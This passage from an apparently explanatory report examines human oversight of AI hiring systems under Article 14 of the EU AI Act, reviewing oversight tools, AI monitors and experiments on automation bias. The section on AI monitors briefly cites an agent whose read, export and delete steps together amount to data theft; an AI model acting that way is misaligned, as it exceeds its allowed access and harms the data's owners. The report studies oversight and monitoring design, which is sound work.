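The table compares the six functions with the five abilities the provider must give overseers under Article 14(4). "Supplied" means the overseer has the ability once the function is installed and connected. "Supported" means the function helps, but the overseer also needs knowledge, judgment or another function.

| Function | Supplied | Supported | Not supplied |
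|---|---|---|---|
| Approval queue | None | Override | Understand and monitor; stay aware of automation bias; interpret; stop |
| Display of confidence and reasons | None | Understand and monitor; stay aware of automation bias, if it includes warnings; interpret; override | Stop |
| Monitoring and alerts | None | Understand and monitor; stop | Stay aware of automation bias; interpret; override |
| Override and stop controls | Override; stop | None | Understand and monitor; stay aware of automation bias; interpret |
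| Decision log | None | Understand and monitor | Stay aware of automation bias; interpret; override; stop |
| Legal dashboard | None | None | All five |

Even the two abilities in the "supplied" column are only means of acting, because the recruiter still has to recognise when to use them.

appliedAI Institute's *Human Oversight*, a guide for engineers, comes to a similar result. It matches engineering practices to four of the abilities, but none to awareness of automation bias. In its view, automation can do little more than collect metrics and supporting information, and people must do the interpreting, deciding and intervening.

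AESIA suggests that providers can include a "forced error" mode to counter automation bias. The mode deliberately produces wrong outputs in a test environment so that the deployer can see which overseers notice. The deployer still has to run the tests and act on the results.

### The case for buying

Even a skilled and conscientious recruiter cannot halt a system that has no stop control, and is unlikely to notice from individual CVs that the rejection rate has doubled. Someone first has to build the stop control and a tool that tracks the rejection rate.

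Building a stop button or a decision log is ordinary engineering, and buyers can test the result much more easily than they can test a recruiter's judgment. On the day of delivery, the employer can press the stop button and check that no more letters go out, or make ten decisions and count the entries in the log.

Specialists may also do this work better than each employer would. AWS's *Using Amazon Augmented AI for Human Review* argues that building a review system is slow and expensive because it involves complex workflows, custom software and large groups of reviewers. AWS has an interest in this argument, but it is plausible. A furniture manufacturer that hires twenty people a year is unlikely to build a good tamper-evident log, whereas a vendor can spread the cost over hundreds of customers and learn from the faults they report.

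Good tools could make some approval steps unnecessary. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), which classifies the ways people take part in automated processes, argues that monitoring with a real ability to intervene may protect people better than an approval step where someone rubber-stamps every output.

The case for oversight software is strongest for large systems. Gaube and colleagues treat technology as an optional part of oversight, which they define as a "deliberate human activity". An employer with thirty applicants could manage with a spreadsheet and a recruiter who has the authority to ignore the AI's scores. Some employers may not need a separate package because the provider can build oversight functions into the AI system. Workday, which makes personnel software, says it designs its systems to require human decisions at critical points and has strengthened their logging.

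Buyers also depend on the vendor's plans and legal knowledge. AWS closed A2I to new customers on 30 July 2026, sixteen months before the high-risk rules apply to hiring. Existing customers can keep using it, but AWS plans no new features. WalkMe updated its guide to Article 14 on 29 July 2026 but still said the duties become enforceable on 2 August 2026, although the EU had already postponed them. The guide also presents Article 14 as a duty of deployers, when it binds providers. IAPP warns that a vendor's certifications and audit evidence do not replace the deployer's own evidence.

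### AI systems that monitor other AI systems

A vendor can also use a second AI system to check the first. In hiring, a second model could compare the screening system's reasons with the CV and flag that the CV lists a job during the supposed employment gap. It might well catch this error more reliably than a tired recruiter.

Henri Sirkkavaara defends a version of this idea for AI agents in the forum discussion *Article 14 at runtime* (2026). An agent might read data, export it and then delete it. Each step can look harmless, but together they look like theft. Sirkkavaara promotes a tool called Vaara, which scores the risk of every action and then permits it, refuses it or sends it to a person. The score should come with a range, because a risk of 0.4 with a range of 0.15 to 0.85 calls for more caution than one with a range of 0.35 to 0.45.

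The case for using such a monitor to select cases for review is strong. Suppose an employer receives 10,000 applications, its screening system wrongly rejects 100 people, and its recruiters have time to check 500 cases. A random selection of 500 would include about five of the wrong rejections. If the monitor selected 500 cases that included 90 of them, the recruiters could correct those 90 but would never see the other ten.

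Some people want monitors to do more than select. In the discussion that Phiri started, Remy Wehrung argues that dedicated AI monitors are probably the most scalable way to supervise AI-assisted decisions. On this view, the law requires human oversight to be available and effective, but does not require a human to perform every part of it. The argument is persuasive where software works faster than people can read. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) observes that AI agents act too fast, and in too great a volume, for the person legally responsible for them to control. If people can check only a tiny fraction of those actions, the rest will go unchecked unless a machine checks them.

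An AI monitor cannot legally replace the human overseer, because the European Commission's text of Article 14 reserves that role for "natural persons". It can choose cases, collect information and hold back a letter, but a person still has to understand the result and act on it.

*Law at the Speed of AI* points out that AI monitors face the same risks as the systems they watch, and that finding a problem does not alone prevent it. A monitor built on the same model as the screening system might misread the same CVs. In reply to Wehrung, Mototsugu Shiraki adds that a monitor can verify that a review took place, but cannot supply the reviewer's reasoning if nobody recorded it. These practical objections do not defeat the argument about scale, but they do mean that the employer needs people to check the monitor too, for instance by reading a random sample of the cases it did not flag.

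*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) proposes that people oversee an agent before and after it acts, since reviewing each action would defeat the purpose of having an agent. Before it starts, people would set rules, limits and values, along with the conditions under which it must hand a case to a person. Afterwards, they would inspect what it did and revise the rules. Baum and colleagues consider this arguably compatible with Article 14, but they intend it to complement human intervention, not replace it.

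According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the form of oversight for agents to be determined case by case, and no system for enforcing rules at runtime can do that yet.

For the employer, such a rule might be "send a recruiter every rejection based on an employment gap". A vendor could program it in an afternoon, but someone at the employer must first realise that the screening system may be mistaking jobs abroad for gaps.

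## How often human reviewers catch a system's errors

An oversight package can show the recruiter a wrong recommendation, but the recruiter still has to notice that it is wrong. Researchers have measured how well people do this in hiring, medicine and child welfare, and the results vary widely.

### Sensitivity and threshold

In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose treating the task of catching errors as signal detection. Signal detection theory describes how people decide from uncertain evidence whether something is there, such as a tumour on a scan. Here, the overseer is trying to detect an error in the system's output.

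In this theory, every recommendation looks suspicious to the reviewer to some degree. Wrong ones look more suspicious on average, but some errors look reasonable and some correct recommendations look odd. How many errors the reviewer catches depends on their sensitivity, meaning how well they can tell wrong recommendations from right ones, and on their threshold, meaning how suspicious a recommendation must look before they reject it. Langer, Baum and Schlicker call the tendency to report errors too readily or too reluctantly "response bias".

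Both follow from the detection rate H and the false alarm rate F, the share of correct outputs the reviewer wrongly rejects:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Here d′ ("d-prime") is the sensitivity and c is the threshold. The function z converts a percentage into the point on a bell curve that has that percentage of the curve below it, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1, and z(2%) is about −2. A reviewer who guesses has a d′ of 0. A positive c means the reviewer is reluctant to reject. The formulas make the simplifying assumption that suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for right and wrong outputs.

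Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 of them are wrong. Reviewer A catches 60 of the errors, misses the other 40, and wrongly rejects 18 of the 900 correct recommendations. The hit rate H is 0.60 and the false-alarm rate F is 0.02, so the sensitivity d′ is 0.25 − (−2.05), or about 2.3, and the response bias c is about 0.9.

The table compares reviewer A with three others who see the same 1,000 recommendations.

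| Reviewer | Errors caught (of 100) | Correct outputs rejected (of 900) | d′ | c | Outputs judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 60 | 18 | 2.3 | 0.9 | 94.2% |
| As sensitive as A, but more suspicious | 80 | 66 | 2.3 | 0.3 | 91.4% |
| Rejects 8% at random | 8 | 72 | 0 | 1.4 | 83.6% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | Not calculable | Not calculable | 90.0% |

Someone who approves everything is right 90% of the time, and the reviewer who catches the most errors scores lower than A. The OECS encyclopedia entry on the theory warns that plain accuracy doesn't separate how well people can tell two things apart from how cautious they are. An employer needs both H and F to know whether its oversight works, and it can calculate them only if it knows which recommendations were wrong.

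### Rare errors and long watches

One in ten of reviewer A's recommendations was wrong. With a better system, the reviewer's detection rate may well fall.

If a missed error and a false alarm are equally bad, a reviewer makes the fewest mistakes with a threshold of c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′, where p is the share of outputs that are wrong and ln is the natural logarithm. For p = 10% the formula gives 0.95, close to reviewer A's threshold. For p = 1% it gives 2.0, and a reviewer as sensitive as A who used that threshold would catch only two of the ten errors in 1,000 outputs. That reviewer need not be lazy, because when 99 recommendations in 100 are right, one that looks slightly odd is probably right too.

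With the better system, eight errors get past the reviewer instead of forty. But when that system wrongly rejects an applicant, the reviewer has only a 20% chance of catching the mistake, down from 60%.

If one missed error counts as much as ten false alarms, the best threshold for p = 1% drops to about 1.0 and the detection rate rises to 56%. A recruiter might not give missed errors that much weight, particularly if the employer only complains about delays.

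People do seem to adjust their threshold in this way. In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, participants received AI advice while deciding whether two photographs showed the same face, and they developed a response bias when mismatched pairs were rarer.

Reviewers catch fewer errors as a long shift goes on, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. A tired reviewer takes in less of each case, which lowers sensitivity. If reviewer A's d′ fell from 2.3 to 1.5 and A still rejected 2% of the correct outputs, the detection rate would fall from 60% to 29%. Gaube and colleagues list lapses in attention, low motivation, poor training and too little viewing time among the reasons an overseer can miss a relevant cue.

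### An experiment with 1,411 professionals

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested oversight in hiring and lending. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. The applicants added up sets of four numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a loan to pay back after it had tripled in value.

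The researchers then trained AI models to predict which applicants would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score. They strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models did not use gender or nationality.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 personnel and banking professionals each chose between the applicants in 12 pairs. Their pay depended on how well one of the applicants they chose had done. A group of 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from a fair model, and 477 had advice from a generic one. The researchers told the last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

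Gaudeul and colleagues reported in a conference abstract that human reviewers followed the AI's advice in 55% of cases, whether or not it was biased. The reviewers had only two applicants to choose from, so choosing at random would have matched the AI's advice half the time.

Even so, the AI changed who got chosen. Professionals who decided alone favoured women and Germans. Those with the fair AI showed no gender preference, but their preference for Germans was no weaker. Those with the generic AI discriminated against women and Italians.

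Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a tendency to ignore a system's advice, rather than automation bias. That fits the 55%, but it didn't make their oversight effective. Even though they ignored much of the advice, its bias still affected the overall outcome, because a small influence in the same direction adds up over thousands of choices. Someone who looked only at how often they disagreed with the AI might have mistaken them for vigilant overseers.

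Another hiring experiment found much heavier reliance on AI. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people screened CVs for 16 occupations with simulated AI systems that preferred candidates of certain races. The American think tank Brookings reports in *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* that participants without AI advice chose mostly white candidates 49.3% of the time. The figure was 90.4% when the AI favoured white candidates for high-status jobs. When the AI favoured non-white candidates, participants chose them 90.7% of the time.

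The figure of about 90% applies to severely biased advice. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) interprets the remaining 10% as a sign that people may recognise the bias, but not enough to cancel it out. The two experiments used different tasks and different kinds of advice, so neither 55% nor 90% is a general rate at which people follow AI.

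### Doctors given faulty advice

Medical experiments come closer to measuring a detection rate, because the researchers usually know the right diagnosis. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, finds the clearest estimate in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product. Twelve of the next forty were wrong.

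| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong | d′, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 0.0 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 0.2 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 0.8 |

The last column applies the formula above, counting a correct rating despite a wrong suggestion as a detected error and a wrong rating despite a correct suggestion as a false alarm. These are minimum values, because a radiologist may have recognised a wrong suggestion but chosen another wrong category. Inexperienced radiologists departed from correct suggestions about as often as they corrected wrong ones. More experienced radiologists did considerably better, but even the most experienced group correctly rated fewer than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions.

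The system was wrong twelve times in forty, which is probably more often than real products are, and the radiologists knew that no patient was waiting for the result. Either condition could have made them more or less careful than they are at work.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. The 44 doctors had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors got the model's unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had deliberately inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

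In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7), and the difference for first-choice diagnosis was 18.3 points. About 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research.

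These averages probably understate the effect of an individual error. If the three sound recommendations helped both groups equally, the whole difference comes from the three flawed ones, and doctors lost about 28 points on each.

However, the trial had no group without AI. Doctors given flawed advice may have scored lower because it misled them, which is automation bias, or because they lacked the good advice the other group received. The trial does show that trained doctors, who were free to ignore the model, did not correct enough of its errors to score as well as the other group.

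*From model failure to system harm* cites a larger randomised study of 457 clinicians, in which systematically biased AI reduced diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points.

*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that suggestions from language models improved less experienced doctors' diagnoses of rare blood diseases, but not specialists' diagnoses. Biased suggestions removed much of the improvement. The doctors who benefit most from an AI system may therefore be poorly placed to oversee it, because they know less than specialists.

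### People and AI compared with either alone

The newest meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many experiments, covers people who work with generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and read the studies, and combined 1,955 results from 420 papers. They express each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations.

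People with AI did better than people alone, with a g of 0.53 (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI does better than about 70% of people without it. But people with AI did worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, with a g of −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18).

The same three researchers had found a similar pattern for mostly older kinds of AI in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), with values of 0.64 and −0.23. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) breaks down that earlier result. The combination beat the people alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, and did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

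This complicates human oversight, because companies tend to buy AI systems for tasks the systems do well. If the screening system is better than the recruiter at picking good applicants, the recruiter's corrections could make the average choice worse.

This finding is limited because only 171 of the 1,955 results, from 54 experiments, include a test of the AI on its own, and the experiments varied so much that the average is a poor guide to any particular workplace. Leaving out eight unusual experiments shrinks the loss from −0.35 to −0.20. Most importantly, the meta-analysis measures average performance at a task, whereas oversight under the AI Act is meant to prevent harm. A reviewer who makes ten good decisions slightly worse and prevents one disastrous decision lowers the average but may still be worth having.

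Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results where people and AI divided a task between them, though they stress that this is a correlation and needs testing in controlled experiments. But an oversight package usually asks the recruiter to judge the same applicant the system has just judged.

### Call workers who saw through a faulty score

Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better than one would expect from the hiring and medical experiments. They answer a child abuse and neglect hotline and decide which reports the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that turns hundreds of pieces of data about a family into a risk score from 1 to 20. When the score for a child's predicted risk of ending up in care reaches 18, the screen labels the report a "mandatory" investigation, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to drop it.

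A technical fault fed wrong values, often zeros, into the tool, so it sometimes displayed the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used this fault to study errors that would have been unethical to introduce on purpose. They recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions on 11,802 reports.

The workers used the tool but didn't rely on its score alone. After it arrived, they investigated 71% of the reports whose correct score called for a mandatory investigation, up from 58% of comparable reports before. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and around 30% of the others. They were about equally likely to investigate reports that should have carried the mandatory label whatever score they saw, even when the displayed risk of care was more than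 12 points too low.

The results of the investigations supported the workers' judgment. Among the reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15 that workers chose to investigate, more than half of those whose displayed score was too low led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the rest.

The reviewers were worse at spotting scores that were too high than scores that were too low. They investigated 66% of all reports that the tool had labelled mandatory and 57% of those it had labelled mandatory by mistake, so they overrode 34% of all the labels and 43% of the wrong ones. If they overrode about a third of the correct labels, d′ was only about 0.3. For scores that were too low, the rates of 60% and 30% give a d′ of about 0.8.

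Both values are far below reviewer A's 2.3, but they are rough and may underrate the workers. The workers had to judge whether a family needed a visit, not whether a score was correct. They could have good reasons to drop a correctly labelled report, such as a recent investigation of the family. Many of the wrong scores were also only slightly wrong, and De-Arteaga and colleagues could check them only against the model's intended scores, not against the actual danger to the child.

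Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) later analyzed the same tool by race in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. They calculated that, in cases where workers had a choice, following the tool alone would have led to investigations of 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of white children. Workers using the tool investigated 50.2% and 43.1%, which cut the gap from 17.9 percentage points to 7.1.

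It is unclear whether the workers were also more accurate than the tool. In the first version of the analysis, the tool alone was right 51.0% of the time and the workers 46.5%. After the county supplied corrected data, the figures were 48.4% for the tool and 50.4% for the workers. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which was more accurate.

### What the call workers had

De-Arteaga and colleagues could not vary the workers' conditions, so they can only suggest why the workers did so well. They put most weight on the information available to the workers, who had heard or read the caller's report and could look up the family's records themselves. When the fault changed a family's past contact with child services to a zero, the county's database still held the correct entry.

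The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had no such advantage, because the researchers deliberately gave them the same details about each applicant as the AI. They might object to how a model used gender, but they had no information about an applicant that the generic model lacked. The radiologists could examine the image themselves, but it was the same one the AI had supposedly analysed. Human review seems to help most when the reviewer has information that the system lacks or has wrong.

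Experience may have been just as important. The call workers had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, so they knew how to read the raw records. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired after the tool arrived would do as well. An employer faces the same problem, because its current recruiters have read thousands of CVs without scores, but their successors may never have done so.

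The workers also had the authority to disagree with the tool. According to *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), the county insisted that the tool did not "dictate" decisions and that supervisors had full discretion. Workers dropped a third of the "mandatory" cases, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to drop each one.

The tool showed only a score, without reasons. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that if the screen had displayed the inputs, the workers might have noticed the fault sooner, or they might have trusted the display and stopped looking at the original records.

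A field experiment in another American county supports the view that information and discussion matter. For *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) took a sample of 4,681 reported families and randomly selected those for whom child-protection teams could consult a similar risk score. The teams, of about five people each, could still decide as they liked. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose teams had access to the score than in the control group, although the teams did not investigate more families overall.

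The teams did not simply investigate the cases with the highest scores. Their notes suggest that having the score saved them from searching through a family's history and led them to discuss what had changed since. They could also ask whether a visit would help, which the score did not predict.

However, the experiment only compared teams with and without a score. The county could not legally or practically let the algorithm decide alone, so Grimon and Mills estimated how it would have done. They concluded that teams with the score were probably better than the algorithm alone. That conclusion is less certain than the fall in injuries, which comes from the randomised comparison.

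Whether the recruiter catches an error depends largely on the kind of error. When the screening system treats a job in Toronto as an employment gap, the recruiter is in a similar position to the call workers, because the correct fact is in the CV and takes a few seconds to find. When the system wrongly predicts how well someone would do the job, the recruiter is more like the radiologists, with the same evidence as the system and no obvious sign of a mistake.

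### Good advice that reviewers reject

Reviewers also override advice they would do better to follow. Most of the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment would have earned significantly more if they had always followed the AI, whether fair or generic. They overrode it so often that those with AI advice earned no more than those without.

De-Arteaga and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people lost confidence in an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, or knowingly gave up accuracy to keep some control. They suggest that how people respond to an algorithm depends on the task. Researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnosis, where there is a fact to discover, and algorithm aversion in forecasting, such as predicting how a student will do on a course. Hiring involves both diagnosis and forecasting, since the recruiter checks applicants' past experience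 and predicts how they will perform.

A warning that makes reviewers more suspicious of everything lowers their threshold for rejecting recommendations without improving their sensitivity. In the table above, the more suspicious reviewer catches 20 more errors than reviewer A but wrongly rejects 48 more correct recommendations. This may be a good exchange if each error could ruin someone's career and each false alarm takes up ten minutes, but it is a bad one if the reviewer replaces sound recommendations with personal preferences. Gaudeul and colleagues found some sign of this, as the professionals' own preferences about gender and nationality influenced their choices just as much with AI advice as without it.

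### When there is no agreed right answer

To measure a detection rate, someone must decide which outputs are wrong. Overseers, providers and judges can disagree about which outputs are unfair. Langer, Baum and Schlicker extend their approach to unfair outputs, but point out that someone must first choose a standard of fairness.

Several reasonable standards conflict. Rudzicz, in *M57*, a university course module on algorithmic bias, covers three common ones and explains that no system can meet all of them when the groups differ in how many people qualify. Applied to hiring, they are:

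- Demographic parity: the system invites the same share of each group.
- Equalised odds: suitable applicants have the same chance of an invitation in each group, and so do unsuitable ones.
- Predictive parity: an invited applicant is equally likely to be suitable, whichever group they belong to.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women are suitable. A system that makes no mistakes invites exactly those 80 people. It meets the second and third standards but not the first, demographic parity, because it invites 50% of the men and 30% of the women. If the recruiter objects, the objection counts as a detected error under demographic parity and as a false alarm under the other two standards. The same recruiter could therefore have a high detection rate under one standard and a high false alarm rate under another.

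Fairness can also conflict with accuracy. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the generic hiring model correctly classified 91.3% of the applicants in the development data, and the fair model 84.5%. A professional who rejected the generic model's bias toward men would have been fairer but might have hired people who were worse at arithmetic. In follow-up interviews, participants tended to put their company's interests before their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

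Allegheny County's tool predicted whether a child would end up in care or be the subject of another report, but the call workers did not measure success by those outcomes. Stapleton and colleagues compare judging the workers that way to scoring players in "a game they are not actually playing".

A dashboard can check any of the three fairness standards, but the employer has to choose one and tell the recruiter which it is. Otherwise, the recruiter cannot know which recommendations to reject.

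## Whether explanations, warnings and training reduce over-reliance

A recruiter who knows which recommendations to reject can still miss them. If a well-designed interface could correct this, an employer would have a good reason to buy one.

*Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on AI-supported fact-checking, sorts most remedies for over-reliance into two groups. Some make people consider the evidence themselves, for instance by asking for their judgement first. Others use explanations or signs of the system's certainty to help people understand the system and how reliable it is.

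A remedy from either group improves detection only if it raises the reviewer's sensitivity (d′) rather than just making them reject more of everything.

### Explanations

A reviewer who sees the system's reasons might notice a bad one. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* on 240 people in Germany and Austria with experience of buying or evaluating used cars. Each participant judged whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable or too high, with advice from the language model GPT-5.1. The advice was right for 75% of the cars in the pool.

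Half of the participants saw a short written explanation with the advice. Half saw two extra verdicts from the model, one based only on the photographs and one based only on the technical details. The researchers tested every combination of these two features, which made four groups, so the table counts each participant twice. The last column shows d′, calculated from the other two columns.

| What participants saw | Wrong advice overridden | Correct advice overridden | d′ |
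|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 40.0% | 30.1% | 0.27 |
| Explanation | 37.7% | 25.4% | 0.35 |
| Overall verdict only | 41.9% | 30.2% | 0.31 |
| Overall verdict and two extra verdicts | 35.8% | 25.3% | 0.30 |

With explanations, people accepted more of the correct advice but did not catch more of the wrong advice. Their odds of a correct decision rose by about 16%, largely because 75% of the advice was right, so accepting more of it led to more correct decisions. Even the best of the four groups was right only 66.9% of the time and would have done better by accepting all the advice.

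The extra verdicts made people less likely to override wrong advice. Participants took agreement between the two verdicts as a sign that the advice was right, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that the advice was no more accurate when the verdicts agreed. Seeing the verdicts disagree did not change participants' decisions.

Explanations can increase reliance on wrong outputs because a language model can produce a fluent argument for a wrong answer as well as for a right one. A busy reviewer may check only whether the argument sounds sensible. "Employment gap: 36 months" sounds like a sensible reason to reject an applicant, even when the applicant spent those months working in Toronto. Mishra and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis in which AI advice improved people's performance but explanations did not improve it further.

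*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) argues that people check advice when the benefit is worth the effort. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), which summarises five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the advice took less effort than doing the task alone.

If a hiring system rejects an applicant for a gap in employment, the recruiter can check that reason by looking at one line of the CV. If it explains the rejection with "low predicted performance" and a chart of forty weighted features, the recruiter has to assess the applicant from scratch. A vendor could therefore make its explanations more useful by linking each reason to the passage in the CV that it came from. This would still not reveal every error, because if the system has overlooked a qualification, its reasons may not mention qualifications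 at all.

### Confidence scores and error rates

The EDPS recommends that systems give confidence scores to help people judge how reliable an output is. The recruiter could then concentrate on the cases with low scores.

Suppose 30 of 300 recommendations are wrong, and 20 of those are among the 60 with the lowest confidence scores. A recruiter who reads only those 60 CVs carefully could find up to 20 errors in two hours, whereas 60 random CVs would contain about six. But if wrong recommendations score as high as right ones, reading the 60 lowest-scoring CVs would reveal no more errors than reading 60 at random. The scores could even do harm by making people trust advice that was no better than the rest, as the agreeing verdicts did in the car experiment.

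A simpler figure is the system's overall error rate. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked 175 students to play doctors and classify tissue samples by which of two colours was more common. An AI system gave advice on 60 samples and was always wrong about one type, which made up ten of the 60. The researchers told one group that 20% of the advice was wrong and another that 80% was correct, and gave a third no figure.

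The first group made errors on 13% of the samples the AI got wrong, the second on 20% and the third on 29%. Only the difference between the first and third groups was statistically significant, and only in the second half of the 60 samples. The figures made no apparent difference on the samples the AI got right. The students who heard about the 20% therefore got better at rejecting wrong advice, rather than simply rejecting more advice.

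A vendor could copy this at almost no cost by changing "80% accurate" on its screen to "wrong in 20% of cases". But it would need to know the error rate for the employer's own applicants, and an error about the predominant colour is much easier to see than most errors about people.

### Warnings about errors

A general warning, which needs no figure, is meant to make people check advice they would otherwise accept out of habit. In two further experiments with the same task, Vicente and Matute told some participants that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased.

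The warning reduced errors in the first of these experiments, which had 198 participants. Those who read it made errors on about 17% of the samples that the AI got wrong, compared with 30% for those who didn't. In the second experiment, with 243 participants, the figures were 32% and 35%, which is not a significant difference. A group that worked without AI made errors on only 4% of the same samples, so the AI's advice had made people worse at an easy task.

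After the researchers switched the AI off, people who had used it without a warning kept making its mistake more often than people who had never used it (24% against 6%). The warned group's rate was 15%, which did not differ significantly from the 6%. The warning may therefore have stopped some people from learning the AI's error, but the evidence is weak because the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other either.

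More than 80% of the AI users in that last experiment said they had noticed errors in the advice. On average they put the error rate at about 20%, close to the true figure of 16.7%, yet they still followed the wrong advice about a third of the time. This is a difficulty for the AI Act, which requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, because knowing that the system made mistakes did not stop these participants from over-relying on it.

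*Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) reports an earlier experiment that comes closer to the recruiter's job. Ninety-three people, mostly psychology students, chose the best five of ten applicants for each of two posts. A dashboard rated the applicants but made three mistakes for each post. In one, it underrated an applicant because it did not recognise the academic title "Magister", much as the screening system fails to recognise a job abroad.

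Participants who had read a warning about system errors opened about 15 pages of detailed information for the first job, compared with eight in the control group. They did not choose better applicants. On average, they made 4.4 of the five correct choices for each job, while the control group made 4.1 for the first and 4.5 for the second. The task may have been too easy to show an improvement, since everyone did well.

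The warned participants also rated their own decisions higher, at 4.3 out of 5 against 3.7. If an employer asked its recruiters whether such a warning had helped, they would probably say yes. The researchers told a third group of participants that they were legally responsible for the decision and would have to give their reasons afterwards, but this didn't lead them to check more.

### The reviewer's own judgement first

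Psychologists call steps that interrupt quick acceptance and make people think "cognitive forcing". The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, which use checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" for this purpose. One such step is to hide the system's recommendation until the reviewer has recorded a judgement, so that they can compare the two. This could backfire if reviewers then stick to their first answer when the system is right.

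*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) tested both possibilities on trainee teachers at a Chinese university, 218 of whom were included in the analysis. They read 12 classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. In one scenario, a student rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work, and the misleading advice was to treat the silence as a lack of engagement.

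One group answered before seeing the AI's recommendation and could then change their answers. Another group saw the recommendation first. Six of the 12 recommendations matched an expert panel's answer, and six contained a deliberate error.

When the advice was misleading, people who judged first gave correct final answers 53.5% of the time, compared with 37.3% for those who saw the advice first. When the advice was good, the figures were 65.2% and 66.2%. The method used for the radiologists gives an estimated d′ of at least 0.5 for those who judged first and 0.1 for the others. Judging first therefore seems to have improved people's ability to detect misleading advice, and not just made them more suspicious.

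Trainees who had judged first still abandoned a correct answer in about 10% of cases after misleading advice. Yan's results also don't rule out a modest loss when advice is good, since the 95% confidence interval for the odds of a correct answer runs from 40% lower to 13% higher. Half of the recommendations were wrong, far more than an employer would tolerate from a product.

The older evidence is mixed. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance more than plain explanations did, but mainly among people who enjoy mental effort (those with a high "need for cognition"). *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* points out that cognitive forcing also made people rely less on correct advice. *AI Watchdog* describes an experiment with 373 participants in which three forms of cognitive forcing did not reduce the influence of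 biased AI advice on judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that users often find the most effective designs frustrating.

An oversight package could easily hide the score until the recruiter has entered a verdict. But the employer would save little time, because the recruiter would have to assess all 300 applicants without the screening system's help. The employer might try to save time by sending the recruiter only the applicants the system recommended rejecting, but then the recruiter would know the recommendation before opening each CV. To prevent that, the package would have to mix in some applicants the system recommended inviting.

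### Forced delays

Software can also make the reviewer wait before answering. This removes the reward for clicking quickly and leaves time to read. If a recruiter has been confirming forty rejections in four minutes, a minimum of 20 seconds each would stretch the work to more than 13 minutes. The minimum would make no difference to someone who already spends two minutes on each CV.

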